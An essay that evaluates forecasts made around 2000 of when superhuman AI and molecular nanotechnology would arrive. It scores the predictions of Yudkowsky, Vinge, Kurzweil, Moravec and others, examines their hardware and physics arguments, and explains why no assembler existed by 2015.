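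This was a forecast of when the Institute's project would probably succeed, and it put 2010, the target in January, among the most likely years. The earlier 2020 date described a world without Yudkowsky's project, while the new estimate described the project itself, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But in January he had told readers that the project's target was not the most likely date, so he had clearly become more optimistic.

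Yudkowsky attributed the change to theoretical progress. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the Institute was founded, he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. The original plan had relied on an open-source industry and a long series of technologies, which the Institute replaced with a private research team and three stages of seed AI. In January he had doubted that a private team could work fast enough, but by October the Institute expected one to finish in about eight to ten years, although it had no working prototype to support the change.

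The Institute called its estimate "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels", and gave no probability. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess for the Singularity had been around 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that a date outside the range no longer seemed very likely. The Institute therefore belongs among those who expected smarter-than-human AI by 2015.

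If we treat the wider range as a 70% interval, which is generous to a range chosen in that way, the Institute gave at least a 70% chance of success by the end of 2020. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 or worse. If we treat the range as a 90% interval, the score is 0.81 or worse. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

The funding condition makes some difference to how harshly we should judge this forecast. Yudkowsky said at about this time that with a hundred million dollars a year, he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity in 2005. The budget in *The Plan to Singularity* was about a thousandth of that. But "heavily contingent" does not specify how much money the 2008 or 2010 date required, so nobody can check whether the condition was met, and it could excuse almost any delay.

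### How the dates came to be quoted

Writers now give different dates for Yudkowsky's early forecast of smarter-than-human AI (2005, 2010 or 2020), depending on which of his statements they used and how much of it survived.

Garfinkel criticizes Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He quotes the Institute's full range and describes it as a prediction, which he dates to 2001, that Yudkowsky's team had a "substantial chance" of building human-level AI before 2010. Apart from the date, this seems a fair summary of "probably around 2008 or 2010", and Garfinkel is right to count the forecast as a failure. He also cites evidence that Yudkowsky still had hopes for a small team in about 2005, when he was describing an AI project that would need only a few brilliant people.

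Other accounts leave out more. The heading of Boys Who Cried AI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the "predicted arrival" as 2010, although the website also quotes the Institute's range of 2005 to 2020. It cites Garfinkel's post as its source but prints a different sentence, in which Yudkowsky guesses when the final stage of seed AI will be "going critical". The warnings about guesswork and funding are missing.

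In a list of Singularity predictions, the writer Kevin Kelly gave 2005 as Yudkowsky's date. That was the earliest year in Yudkowsky's range, and the year he had said he would like. Kelly listed 2004 for Bostrom, whose published views on the date ranged over most of the century.

Yudkowsky set 2010 as a target in *The Plan to Singularity* in January, and the Institute, which he helped to run, gave it as a likely date in October. The two are easy to confuse, but only the Institute's estimate can be quoted, roughly, as a forecast for 2010. The failure of that estimate counts against Yudkowsky's judgement as a forecaster, while the missed target does not.

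Yudkowsky's forecast of 2020 has also failed, as has an earlier one. In 1996 he combined a hardware trend with a simple model of computers improving their own hardware, and calculated a Singularity in 2021. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, includes this calculation in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Over four years, his published dates for AI moved from 2021 to 2020 to about 2008 or 2010.

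### Vinge, Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil

The other well-known forecasters of the period mostly gave later dates, and wider ranges.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, adding that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

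Vinge gave no probability, but we can roughly estimate what he might have said about 2015. If "surprised" means a 5% chance at each end, with the remaining 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, the chance by the end of 2015 is 5% + 90% × 11/26, or about 43%. This would score 0.19, slightly better than always saying 50%. He might well have put more weight on the later years, which would improve his score.

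Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge* sets the deadline at 2023, thirty years after the essay, and marks the forecast as a failure. That is correct for the essay's first sentence, but Vinge also gave a more specific range, which has several years left. That forecast will be wrong if nobody has created a smarter-than-human intelligence by the end of 2030. Vinge kept to it while others were postponing theirs. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that he still had the same schedule in mind and that, barring a catastrophe, the Singularity was the most likely outcome for the fairly near future.

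Bostrom was more tentative. According to AI Impacts, his 1997 paper treated superintelligence as plausible in the first third of this century, and in 2008 he put the chance of that at no more than 50%. In a 2000 paper, he argued only that people should take the prospect of human-level AI before 2050 seriously. None of these statements commits him to anything by 2015. Because he gave superintelligence at most an even chance by about 2033, its absence then would count only mildly against his forecast.

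In the late 1990s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected cheap computers to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. But he thought robots with the full intellectual abilities of a person would take until about 2040.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had the most definite date. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, and he gave the same year in his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reports that he put the Singularity at around 2045. Yudkowsky hoped to see that kind of change happen in an afternoon, whereas Kurzweil expected it about 16 years after a machine could converse like a person.

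Kurzweil bet money on his earlier date. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with each man staking $10,000 and the winnings going to charity. They agreed in advance on how judges would conduct the test, which matters because a machine that fools someone in a short chat might fail a long interview. If they cared about the money, each man must have thought he was more likely than not to win, but the bet doesn't show whether Kurzweil was 55% or 95% confident.

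### How unusual was 2015?

Less famous people gave earlier dates. *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a collection of links with a commentary on Singularity dates, gives a "gut-feeling estimate" from about 1998 that technology would likely reach the level required for a Singularity between late 2010 and late 2014. Its author noticed that others tended to move their predictions later as time passed, and said he would try to stick to his own. It is one of the few forecasts of the time whose entire range fell before 2015.

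*Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an introduction for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, reports that supporters' predictions for when it would happen ranged from "now" to about 2030. The earliest predictions for a sudden jump to superhuman AI were between 2005 and 2010. Predicting 2015 would therefore have been ordinary among supporters, though they disagreed by decades.

The table leaves out target dates and shows what each forecaster expected.

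| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Date given | How sure | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | "Surprised" if outside the range | Open |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky | Singularity | 2021 | Neither range nor probability | Failed |
| 1997 | Bostrom | Superintelligence | First third of the century | "Plausible"; no more than half (2008) | Open |
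| About 1998 | *Futurist Thought and Singularity* | Technology needed for a Singularity | Late 2010 to late 2014 | "Likely" | Failed |
| Late 1990s | Moravec | Robots with human intellect | About 2040 | No probability | Open |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Passing the Turing test | By 2029 | No probability, but a later bet | Open |
| 1999–2000 | Yudkowsky | Seed AI, at the current rate of progress | 2020 | Neither range nor probability | Failed |
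| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Its own AI surpasses people | 2005–2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Range, no probability | Failed |

Only two of the eight forecasters gave 2015 or earlier as their most likely date, and one of them was an organisation predicting its own success. Vinge's range also included 2015 but extended to 2030. The early forecasts have failed more often only because the later dates have not yet arrived, so we cannot yet judge from the table whether the cautious forecasters were more accurate.

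In a survey of the field, *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) wrote that forecasters placed the singularity about 20 to 140 years away, or between 2021 and 2141. That range makes 2015 look even more unusual, though Smart evidently left out the earliest dates in circulation or did not take them seriously.

Unlike most AI researchers, all these people had chosen to write about the Singularity. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. Many had become cautious because of the field's early failures. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that in 1978 machines would reach this level and then improve explosively. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

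Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011–2012. A count of such forecasts therefore mostly reflects who liked to make them. People in the same circle also kept some of the records. Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions used databases that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled at the Singularity Institute.

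A survey of AI researchers in 2000 would be a better comparison, but Muehlhauser knew of none between 1972 and 2005. In the 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Some 27% chose twenty years or less and another 32% chose twenty to fifty years, so a majority expected it by 2022. Those who answered in the 2000s were much less hopeful:

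- In 2005, AI Impacts reports, 26 technology experts gave a median date of 2085 for AI that could functionally replicate a human brain.
- In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years of AI research, 82% of respondents to an informal poll thought that simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than fifty years or never happen. The combined figure appears in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide that tabulates such surveys.
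- In 2009, the same guide shows, participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave dates of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

The third group's forecast is more informative, because the first two groups were answering demanding questions and the first may have included few people who worked on AI. Members of the third group had gone to a conference about building machines with general intelligence, so they were probably more optimistic than most of the field, but they still put the chance by 2020 at only about one in ten.

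## Why did they expect it so soon?

Most of the dates near 2015 came from extending a trend. Forecasters took changes that had been steady for decades, such as the shrinking of chip parts and the falling price of computing, and projected when parts would be as small as molecules or computers as powerful as brains. Others argued from physics that if no natural law ruled out an assembler or a thinking machine, only engineering stood in the way, and that the first one built would help build the rest. Several of the trends held up well, but that was not enough to produce the predicted machines.

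### Shrinking chip parts

Drexler argued in *Wired* in 1993 that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". He expected devices to shrink to molecular dimensions and the energy needed to switch one to fall to the scale of molecular vibrations, so that a million of the day's supercomputers could fit in a pocket. Elon University keeps the passage in a database of old predictions.

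Whether the trend pointed to 2015 depends on what counts as molecular. The chip industry's 2001 forecasts, reprinted by the National Academies, showed a transistor's gate (the part that switches the current) shrinking from 65 nanometres in 2001 to 9 in 2016, halving about every five years. At that rate, the gate would reach one nanometre, roughly the size of a small molecule, in about 2033, and the width of an atom in the early 2040s. But some molecular structures are much larger. A ribosome, the natural machine that Drexler took as his model, is more than 20 nanometres across, so a 9-nanometre gate would already be smaller.

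The later dates are close to 2035, the year Yudkowsky remembered from a graph and set aside in his 1999 essay. In a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, he gave the year as 2040 and added, "yeah, right! Have you read the news lately?" He was probably thinking of experiments in which researchers had used microscopes to move single atoms. If so, he was comparing a general trend with the most delicate work anyone had done in a laboratory.

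Chip parts did keep shrinking. By 2015 manufacturers were selling "14-nanometre" chips, although by then the number was the name of a generation and no longer the length of a particular part. This brought nobody much closer to an assembler, because chipmaking doesn't control where individual atoms go. Manufacturers project a pattern onto silicon with light, then use chemicals to add or remove material in the exposed areas. The patterns can be very fine, but even a cube of silicon 10 nanometres on a side contains about 50,000 atoms.

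A transistor moves electrons, and shrinking it does not enable it to pick up a molecule and bond it in a chosen place, as an assembler must. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom Moore's law is named, said in 2005 that making one small machine was different from connecting billions of them, and that he did not expect nanotechnology to replace electronics in the foreseeable future.

*How long?* (2008), a blog post in favour of molecular manufacturing, makes the argument in the opposite direction. It claims that someone will have to develop the technology between 2010 and 2020 "if we are to keep the computer hardware revolution on schedule". But the schedule could slip, or chip makers could find another way to keep to it, and over the following years both happened to some extent. The post concedes that no law prevents the schedule from slipping, and warns readers against thinking that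 the technology will appear regardless of what anyone does.

The chip industry encouraged such hopes. *Nanotech in Microchips by 2015*, a post by dotwhynot on the technology site Slashdot, passed on a report that the chip makers' roadmap included a possible move beyond silicon by 2015. Manufacturers still make nearly all chips from silicon.

Competition also kept the chip trend going. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described the regular doubling of computer power as something the industry took for granted, so that companies that failed to keep up lost business. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by Damien Broderick, adds that this pressure brings funding for research into many possible breakthroughs at once, so someone is likely to find the next step. Molecular manufacturing had no similar pressure, because no company was losing customers to a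 rival with better assemblers.

### From possible to soon

Yudkowsky made a version of the argument from physical possibility in his 1999 essay, quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He pointed out that laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into the corresponding protein, and lacked only the right sequence. If a time machine could bring back 100 kilobytes from the future, he wrote, that would be enough to describe a protein that could make the necessary device, and nanotechnology would arrive overnight.

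The missing piece could be short and still take a long time to find. A hundred kilobytes is only about as much text as a long essay, but there are about 10²⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different files of that size, and in 1999 a chemist had few ways to tell whether a new protein would do something useful without making it.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that researchers in his field get used to stating a problem clearly and knowing exactly what would count as a solution, but having no idea how to find one. He agreed that molecular robots and superintelligent AI were compatible with known physics, but he didn't think this made them near. When faced with a question that hard, he preferred to look for an easier one that somebody would have to answer first.

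In the comments, Michael Vassar replied that nanotechnology was a different kind of problem. He saw it as the culmination of precision machining and thought the end was already in sight when Feynman described it fifty years earlier. In his view, most of what remained was a series of engineering challenges.

The disagreement is about what was still missing. A confident forecast may be reasonable if engineers know the principles and need only time and money, but it is much harder to date a step that nobody yet knows how to do. Phoenix, one of the optimists, acknowledged in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005) that nobody had yet worked out and verified a complete set of reactions for building arbitrary shapes in a hard solid such as diamond. The nanofactories he had in mind required this chemistry.

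The laboratory results of the time help to explain why the gap looked small. Phoenix listed several:

- Masakazu Aono's group had moved individual silicon atoms around a crystal and automated the process to make flat patterns.
- Mark Hersam had removed single chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon at room temperature.
- Noriaki Oyabu had pulled out single silicon atoms and put them back by mechanical force alone, though he had not reported building a pattern of several atoms.
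- Shiping Liao and Nadrian Seeman had built a DNA device that could be set to guide the construction of different DNA strands.

Each of these achievements used a principle that an assembler would need, but none showed how to combine those principles in one device that works quickly and makes few errors.

Some advocates made the date depend on effort. *How long?* compares the task to the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, and ends by saying that a lot depends on when we start. In October 1997, Yudkowsky wrote that "Big Money" would not go into reaching the Singularity for several years. He gave two-to-one odds that, once it did, either the Singularity or the death of the world would follow within two years. Nobody paid for a large programme of either kind at the time, so these conditional forecasts were never properly tested. Advocates who published a date without such a condition were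 in effect assuming that the funding would arrive as well as the science.

### The first assembler and its copies

Optimists could also admit that the first assembler would be slow and crude, because they expected it to build better ones. Phoenix explained the attraction by calculating how long a tool takes to build its own weight.

A scanning probe microscope, the kind of instrument that can move single atoms, weighs about two kilograms and might carry out ten automated operations a second. If each operation adds one carbon atom, the microscope needs about 10²⁵ seconds to build its own weight, or some 300 million billion years. (Phoenix gives 10²⁶ seconds, but his own figures imply the lower number.)

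If the tool is ten times smaller in each direction, it weighs a thousand times less and can move about ten times faster, so it builds its own weight in a ten-thousandth of the time. Shrinking it from 10 centimetres to 100 nanometres, a factor of a million, cuts the time by a factor of 10²⁴, to about ten seconds. Phoenix thought even 10,000 seconds would make the technology very worthwhile. He also calculated that a primitive nanofactory might build another, perhaps twice as big, in less than a day. If every factory made one copy a day, a single factory could become a billion in a month.

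Many forecasters expected the first assembler to transform the world almost immediately. Other technologies take decades to spread because people have to build the factories, but the forecasters expected these factories to build copies of themselves.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to make the first machine. The difficulty was putting every atom in the right place and ending up with something that worked. Speed alone would not have been the obstacle, because on Phoenix's figures a tool 100 nanometres across would contain about 10⁸ atoms, which one microscope could in principle place in around four months.

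Doubling also requires machines that can make all of their own parts. If a machine can make only 99% of them, someone has to supply the rest for every copy, so the number of machines grows only as fast as that person works. Phoenix treated control of molecular assembly and the ability to make more manufacturing systems as separate milestones. He thought that the first had almost been reached and that the second was a fairly small step away for machines made of chain-like molecules. Both judgements were much more doubtful than the calculation of how fast the machines would multiply afterwards.

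### Hardware as powerful as a brain

AI forecasters' favourite graph showed how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy over time. To get a date from it, they needed to know how much computing a brain does.

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, whose workings scientists understood unusually well. By his count, it detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

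In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure.

If computers now do *C* operations a second, a brain needs *R*, and speed for a given price doubles every *T* years, the wait is *T* × log₂(*R*/*C*) years. A cheap computer in 1998 did very roughly 10⁹ operations a second. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is 100,000 times more, or about 17 doublings. At 18 months each, that is 25 years, so cheap hardware would match a brain in 2023. If a brain needs a thousand times less, the wait is ten doublings shorter, which moves the date 15 years earlier, to 2008.

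The table shows how the date changes with the other estimates and with the speed of doubling.

| Operations a second needed | Source of the figure | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | Moravec's 1998 figure, cut a thousandfold | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 |
| 10¹³ | Moravec, mid-1980s | 2011 | 2018 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
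| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2022 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 10¹⁷ | Yudkowsky, 1996 | 2025 | 2038 | 2051 |

Moravec expected home computers to have brain-scale hardware before 2030. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity to be higher, but he expected such hardware in about 2020 because he assumed that computer capacity would double every year. He also argued that the doubling was speeding up, and the academic text *Physical Limits of Computing* repeats this claim.

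If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only five years, so a forecaster could admit to large errors and still feel fairly sure of the decade. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled raising his own estimate tenfold, from 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s. He raised it again to 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

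These forecasts predicted hardware well. According to Moravec, several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations a second by 2004. Graphics cards costing about $1,000 reached 10¹⁴ around 2020, if we count low-precision arithmetic.

The weak step was from hardware to intelligence, but Moravec had an argument for it too. He said that AI programs ran on computers of about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers bought cheaper machines as prices fell and had to share them among more groups. He concluded that thirty years of disappointing results were little evidence of what AI could do on better machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

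This was a good reply to people who thought AI had already failed. Moravec's other evidence was weaker. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one thirtieth of the processing power that Moravec assigned to a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But he gave no independent reason for that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had been ten times slower, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

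Moravec, the best-known hardware forecaster of the period, allowed some twenty years after the hardware became cheap for the remaining work on machine intelligence. In *Rise of the Robots*, written in about 1999, he predicted that robot brains running 10¹⁴ instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence only by 2050.

Yudkowsky (2021) later pointed out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how fast researchers learn about intelligence, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. The graph shows only the first. A programmer who knew enough about intelligence might build a mind with much less computing than a brain uses, while one who didn't might fail even with much more.

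The essay is an invented conversation in which Moravec predicts human-level AI for 2010. Several readers thought this unfair. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that Moravec's 1988 book had given dates for the hardware that human-level AI would need. Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to be powerful enough before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to catch up by 2030. The researcher Carl Shulman defended the use of hardware trends in general. He thought it natural to give hardware the most attention because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few.

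Experiments with chess programs partly support both sides. Christiano estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while hardware had improved by a factor of far more than 1,000. Measured that way, hardware mattered more. But no practical amount of extra hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015 programs. The hardware graph was therefore relevant evidence about AI, but it wasn't enough on its own to predict a date.

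Forecasters who looked at software had a similar problem. Doug Lenat had spent two decades on Cyc, a program that stores common-sense facts as logical statements. In 2005 he told *New Scientist* that a singularity would arrive in less than ten years. According to IEET, a futurist think tank, he reasoned that Cyc had about three million statements and was nearing the number it needed to start collecting knowledge for itself. However, nobody knew how many statements Cyc would need to do that.

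### How Yudkowsky moved from 2035 to 2008

In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, a member of the Extropians list, remarked that the expected date of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied on 17 January with an unusually direct explanation of why he had changed his mind.

The 2025 date had come from a calculation about computer hardware. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, assumed that matching the brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, that the computers of the day could do 10¹², and that their power doubled every 18 months. At that rate, computers would match the brain in 25 years, in late 2021. He then supposed that computers would take over the research. The next doubling would still take 18 months, but the computers would then think twice as fast, so the following doubling would take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. These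 times add up to three years, which puts the Singularity in about 2025. He admitted in the same message that the arguments were "actually totally implausible".

His starting point of 10¹² came from a supercomputer, whereas Moravec's forecast was for a machine that cost no more than a used car. That difference alone amounted to a factor of a thousand or more, or at least 15 years.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had cut the computing requirement by "three or four orders of magnitude". Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, he argued, so a brain can work quickly only by doing a vast number of things at once. Even a simple job like running a spreadsheet would take enormous numbers of processors that slow. A computer that performs billions of steps one after another should therefore need far fewer operations in total than a brain does.

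The principle is sound, since a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one and the reverse often fails. But the message doesn't show why the saving should be a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold, and it could have been much smaller for the kinds of work brains do. Yudkowsky still considered the principle obvious when he repeated it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

The cut is large enough to explain the whole change of date. A cut of three orders of magnitude brings the date forward by 15 years and a cut of four brings it forward by 20, so 2025 becomes a year between 2005 and 2010. The reduced figure, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, was also reasonable, since it matched Moravec's estimates. A forecaster with a fairly conventional view of the brain could therefore arrive at 2008 by basing the forecast on supercomputers and assuming the software would be ready.

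Yudkowsky believed that he nearly had the software. The first reason in his message, and apparently the main one, was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. His forecast needed this claim because the hardware graph could not show when the software would be ready. He had not built it, and his only evidence that he could was his confidence in his own ideas.

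He gave two more reasons. The first was that nanotechnology, and to a lesser extent cognitive science and commercial AI, had moved much faster than he expected. The second was that he had changed the question from, in effect, how absurd it was to imagine himself drawing a pension to when he needed to act if he wanted to act before the Singularity. The new question favors an early date, as setting target dates had. But in the same message he described 2025 as ridiculously far beyond "the point of expected Singularity", so he was also treating the early date as a forecast.

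Yudkowsky had arrived at 2008 in October 1997, before any of these reasons appeared, by extrapolating the forecasts themselves. He believed that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, or one year earlier with each year that passed. In 1995 it was 25 years away. If it kept moving at that rate, the calendar would reach it around the start of 2008. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet" and said he found it strangely compelling.

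It relied on his memory that Moravec had first calculated 2035 in about 1980, but Moravec remembers otherwise. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the hardware in about ten years, and by the end of the 1970s he thought a serious effort would take about twenty. In the 1980s he expected affordable hardware by 2020 or 2030. His dates were moving later, but the conditions changed each time, so these are not successive forecasts of one event.

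### What the sceptics got right

In reply to the 1997 calculation, Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, said that the Singularity always seemed to be 20 to 30 years away, as AI had been since the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that the old forecasts had been wildly optimistic, while his own was based on rates of progress. Finney was right to be skeptical at least about 2008, which passed without a Singularity.

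Finney also predicted that computer technology would hit "a big wall" within ten years, because parts could not keep shrinking unless voltages fell, and voltages could fall only so far. He was partly right. In the mid-2000s manufacturers could no longer lower voltages as before, and processor speeds levelled off, but they kept shrinking the parts and put several processors on each chip. Yudkowsky had dismissed the prediction and listed technologies that he said would get round the wall. Of these, copper wiring and parallel processing did help, but quantum transistors and nanotechnology in Drexler's sense did not.

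Optimists had good reason to distrust warnings that chips would soon stop improving. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had explained in detail why progress was about to end. Chip components were nearly as small as the wavelength of the light used to make them, and random variation in the number of impurity atoms threatened to ruin the circuits. The industry solved these problems and progress sped up, because the engineers had underestimated how much money would go into finding solutions. But some forecasters applied this lesson from an established industry to machines that nobody had yet built.

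Sceptics about AI were often just as confident. Moravec wrote that many long-time researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and suggested a few centuries instead. Aaronson said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia. They were right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2015, but progress since then makes their estimates look much too long.

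Yudkowsky replied to Aaronson that people who don't know how to solve a problem will feel that it is very hard, and may mistake that feeling for knowledge that the solution is far away. This still seems right. Atomic energy looked fifty years off, or impossible, when it was five years off. Yudkowsky also wrote that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, could not be used to predict when AI would arrive, and that nobody could predict well whether it would be soon or late. By that standard, his own forecast of 2008 or 2010 had been far too definite.

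More moderate sceptics objected mainly to the schedule. *rupturing nanotech rapture* (2014), a blog post, describes one such critique in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. The critic accepted that people might eventually achieve the goals of advanced nanotechnology, but later than predicted and by other methods.

### The internet boom and the search for money

Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, ten weeks before technology shares peaked on the Nasdaq. He wanted AI to develop in "Internet time", with the same explosive growth as the Web. The open-source industry he proposed would copy the Web's division of labour, in which small teams had written the basic protocols and everyone else supplied the content. He expected a huge market because information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States.

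The comparison with the Web left out the hardest part, designing the core, though it was natural in 2000. The Web spread quickly because its core was simple and already worked, so anyone could add a page without discovering anything. Yudkowsky thought an AI core would take a tremendous amount of brilliant and original design, which nobody had done.

The boom also made it easier to imagine who would pay. Yudkowsky hoped that the Singularity would become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires, who would eventually provide most of the Institute's money. Rising share prices plausibly made forecasters expect a faster future too, but that is a guess. The Web appears in the plan as a model for how an industry can grow, and Yudkowsky's reasons for his dates in January 2001, after shares had fallen a long way, don't mention the market.

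Critics have also suspected that people chose early dates to raise money. That explanation doesn't fit the government agencies well, because the White House said publicly that many of its goals might take 20 years or more. Money seems to have influenced the words that agencies and companies used more than the dates they gave. In *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology*, Merkle complained that people were applying "nanotechnology" to stain-resistant trousers and suntan lotion, and mentioned the word's remarkable ability to raise share prices and secure research funding. Companies could use the label this way without promising an assembler by 2015. Merkle supported molecular manufacturing, however, so he had a stake in how the word was used.

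The advocates had a clearer motive to predict early dates, since a donor is more likely to give to a project that might succeed in eight years than in eighty. But Yudkowsky first proposed 2008 almost three years before there was an institute to fund, and he openly warned supporters in his plan that it might miss 2010. Fundraising probably didn't lead him to choose that date, though once the Institute depended on donations, it had little reason to look for a later one.

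## Why was there no assembler by 2015?

By 2015 physicists could put single atoms in chosen places on a few carefully prepared surfaces, and chemists could make DNA fold into almost any flat shape about 100 nanometres across. An assembler has to bond molecules together in chosen places, layer upon layer, millions of times with hardly any mistakes, and nobody could do that. Smalley thought no machine ever would. Drexler and his supporters blamed a lack of money and organised effort. Several of the scientists who studied the proposals most closely thought some version was possible, but far harder than its supporters believed. The evidence fits their view best, though nobody ran the large project that would have tested Drexler's view.

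### What laboratories could do by 2015

In Drexler's designs, each device must position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, a million times a second, with very few errors. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tool 100 nanometres across contains about 10⁸ atoms, so a machine that adds one atom at a time needs an error rate of about one in 10⁸ to have even a 37% chance of making a perfect copy. At an error rate of 1%, it will more likely than not have made a mistake by the 69th atom. Engineers can design parts that tolerate some faults, but probably not one in every hundred atoms.

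The instrument closest to an assembler's arm is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp needle less than a nanometre above a surface and can push, lift or knock away single atoms. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's congressionally ordered review of the US nanotechnology programme, describes what these microscopes had achieved. Many of the experiments put metal atoms on smooth metal, which holds them so weakly that the pattern survives only at very low temperatures. A few experimenters had controlled strong bonds. Saw-Wai Hla and his colleagues, for example, used a microscope's tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

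The most practical method removed atoms instead of adding them. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and knocked off chosen hydrogen atoms with a current from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. Other chemicals then reacted only at the bare spots, and the pattern was stable at room temperature. Australian researchers used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. In 2012 Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney made a transistor whose working part was one phosphorus atom, placed within about one atomic spacing of its intended position.

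This method is atomically precise, but the tip only cuts a stencil one atom deep. The added material comes from a gas that settles wherever the silicon is bare. The method also needs an almost flawless silicon surface and a tip that ends in a single atom. It provides no general way to choose which atom to add next or to build upwards.

Positioning atoms was also slow. In 2016 Sander Otte's group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of chlorine atoms on copper, taking about ten minutes to write each block of 64 bits. If one bit counts as one operation, the group performed about one operation every ten seconds, roughly ten million times slower than Drexler's figure.

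DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, is much faster because the molecules assemble themselves. The chemist mixes a long strand of viral DNA with about 200 short strands, each of which sticks to chosen parts of the long one and pulls them together. The chemist then heats and cools the mixture, which produces billions of copies of the design. Rothemund's shapes were about 100 nanometres across, with details of about 6 nanometres, roughly 40 times the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

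DNA origami often came out with strands missing. In 2018 researchers found that the short strands at the edges were present only 48% of the time, and those in the middle up to 95%. Even if every strand were present 95% of the time, only about one structure in 28,000 would have all 200. Origami works because it keeps its overall shape without some of its strands, but a machine with moving parts would tolerate fewer errors. The National Research Council had identified this as a general limit of simple self-assembly, which cannot correct mistakes, so its yield falls towards zero as the number of parts grows.

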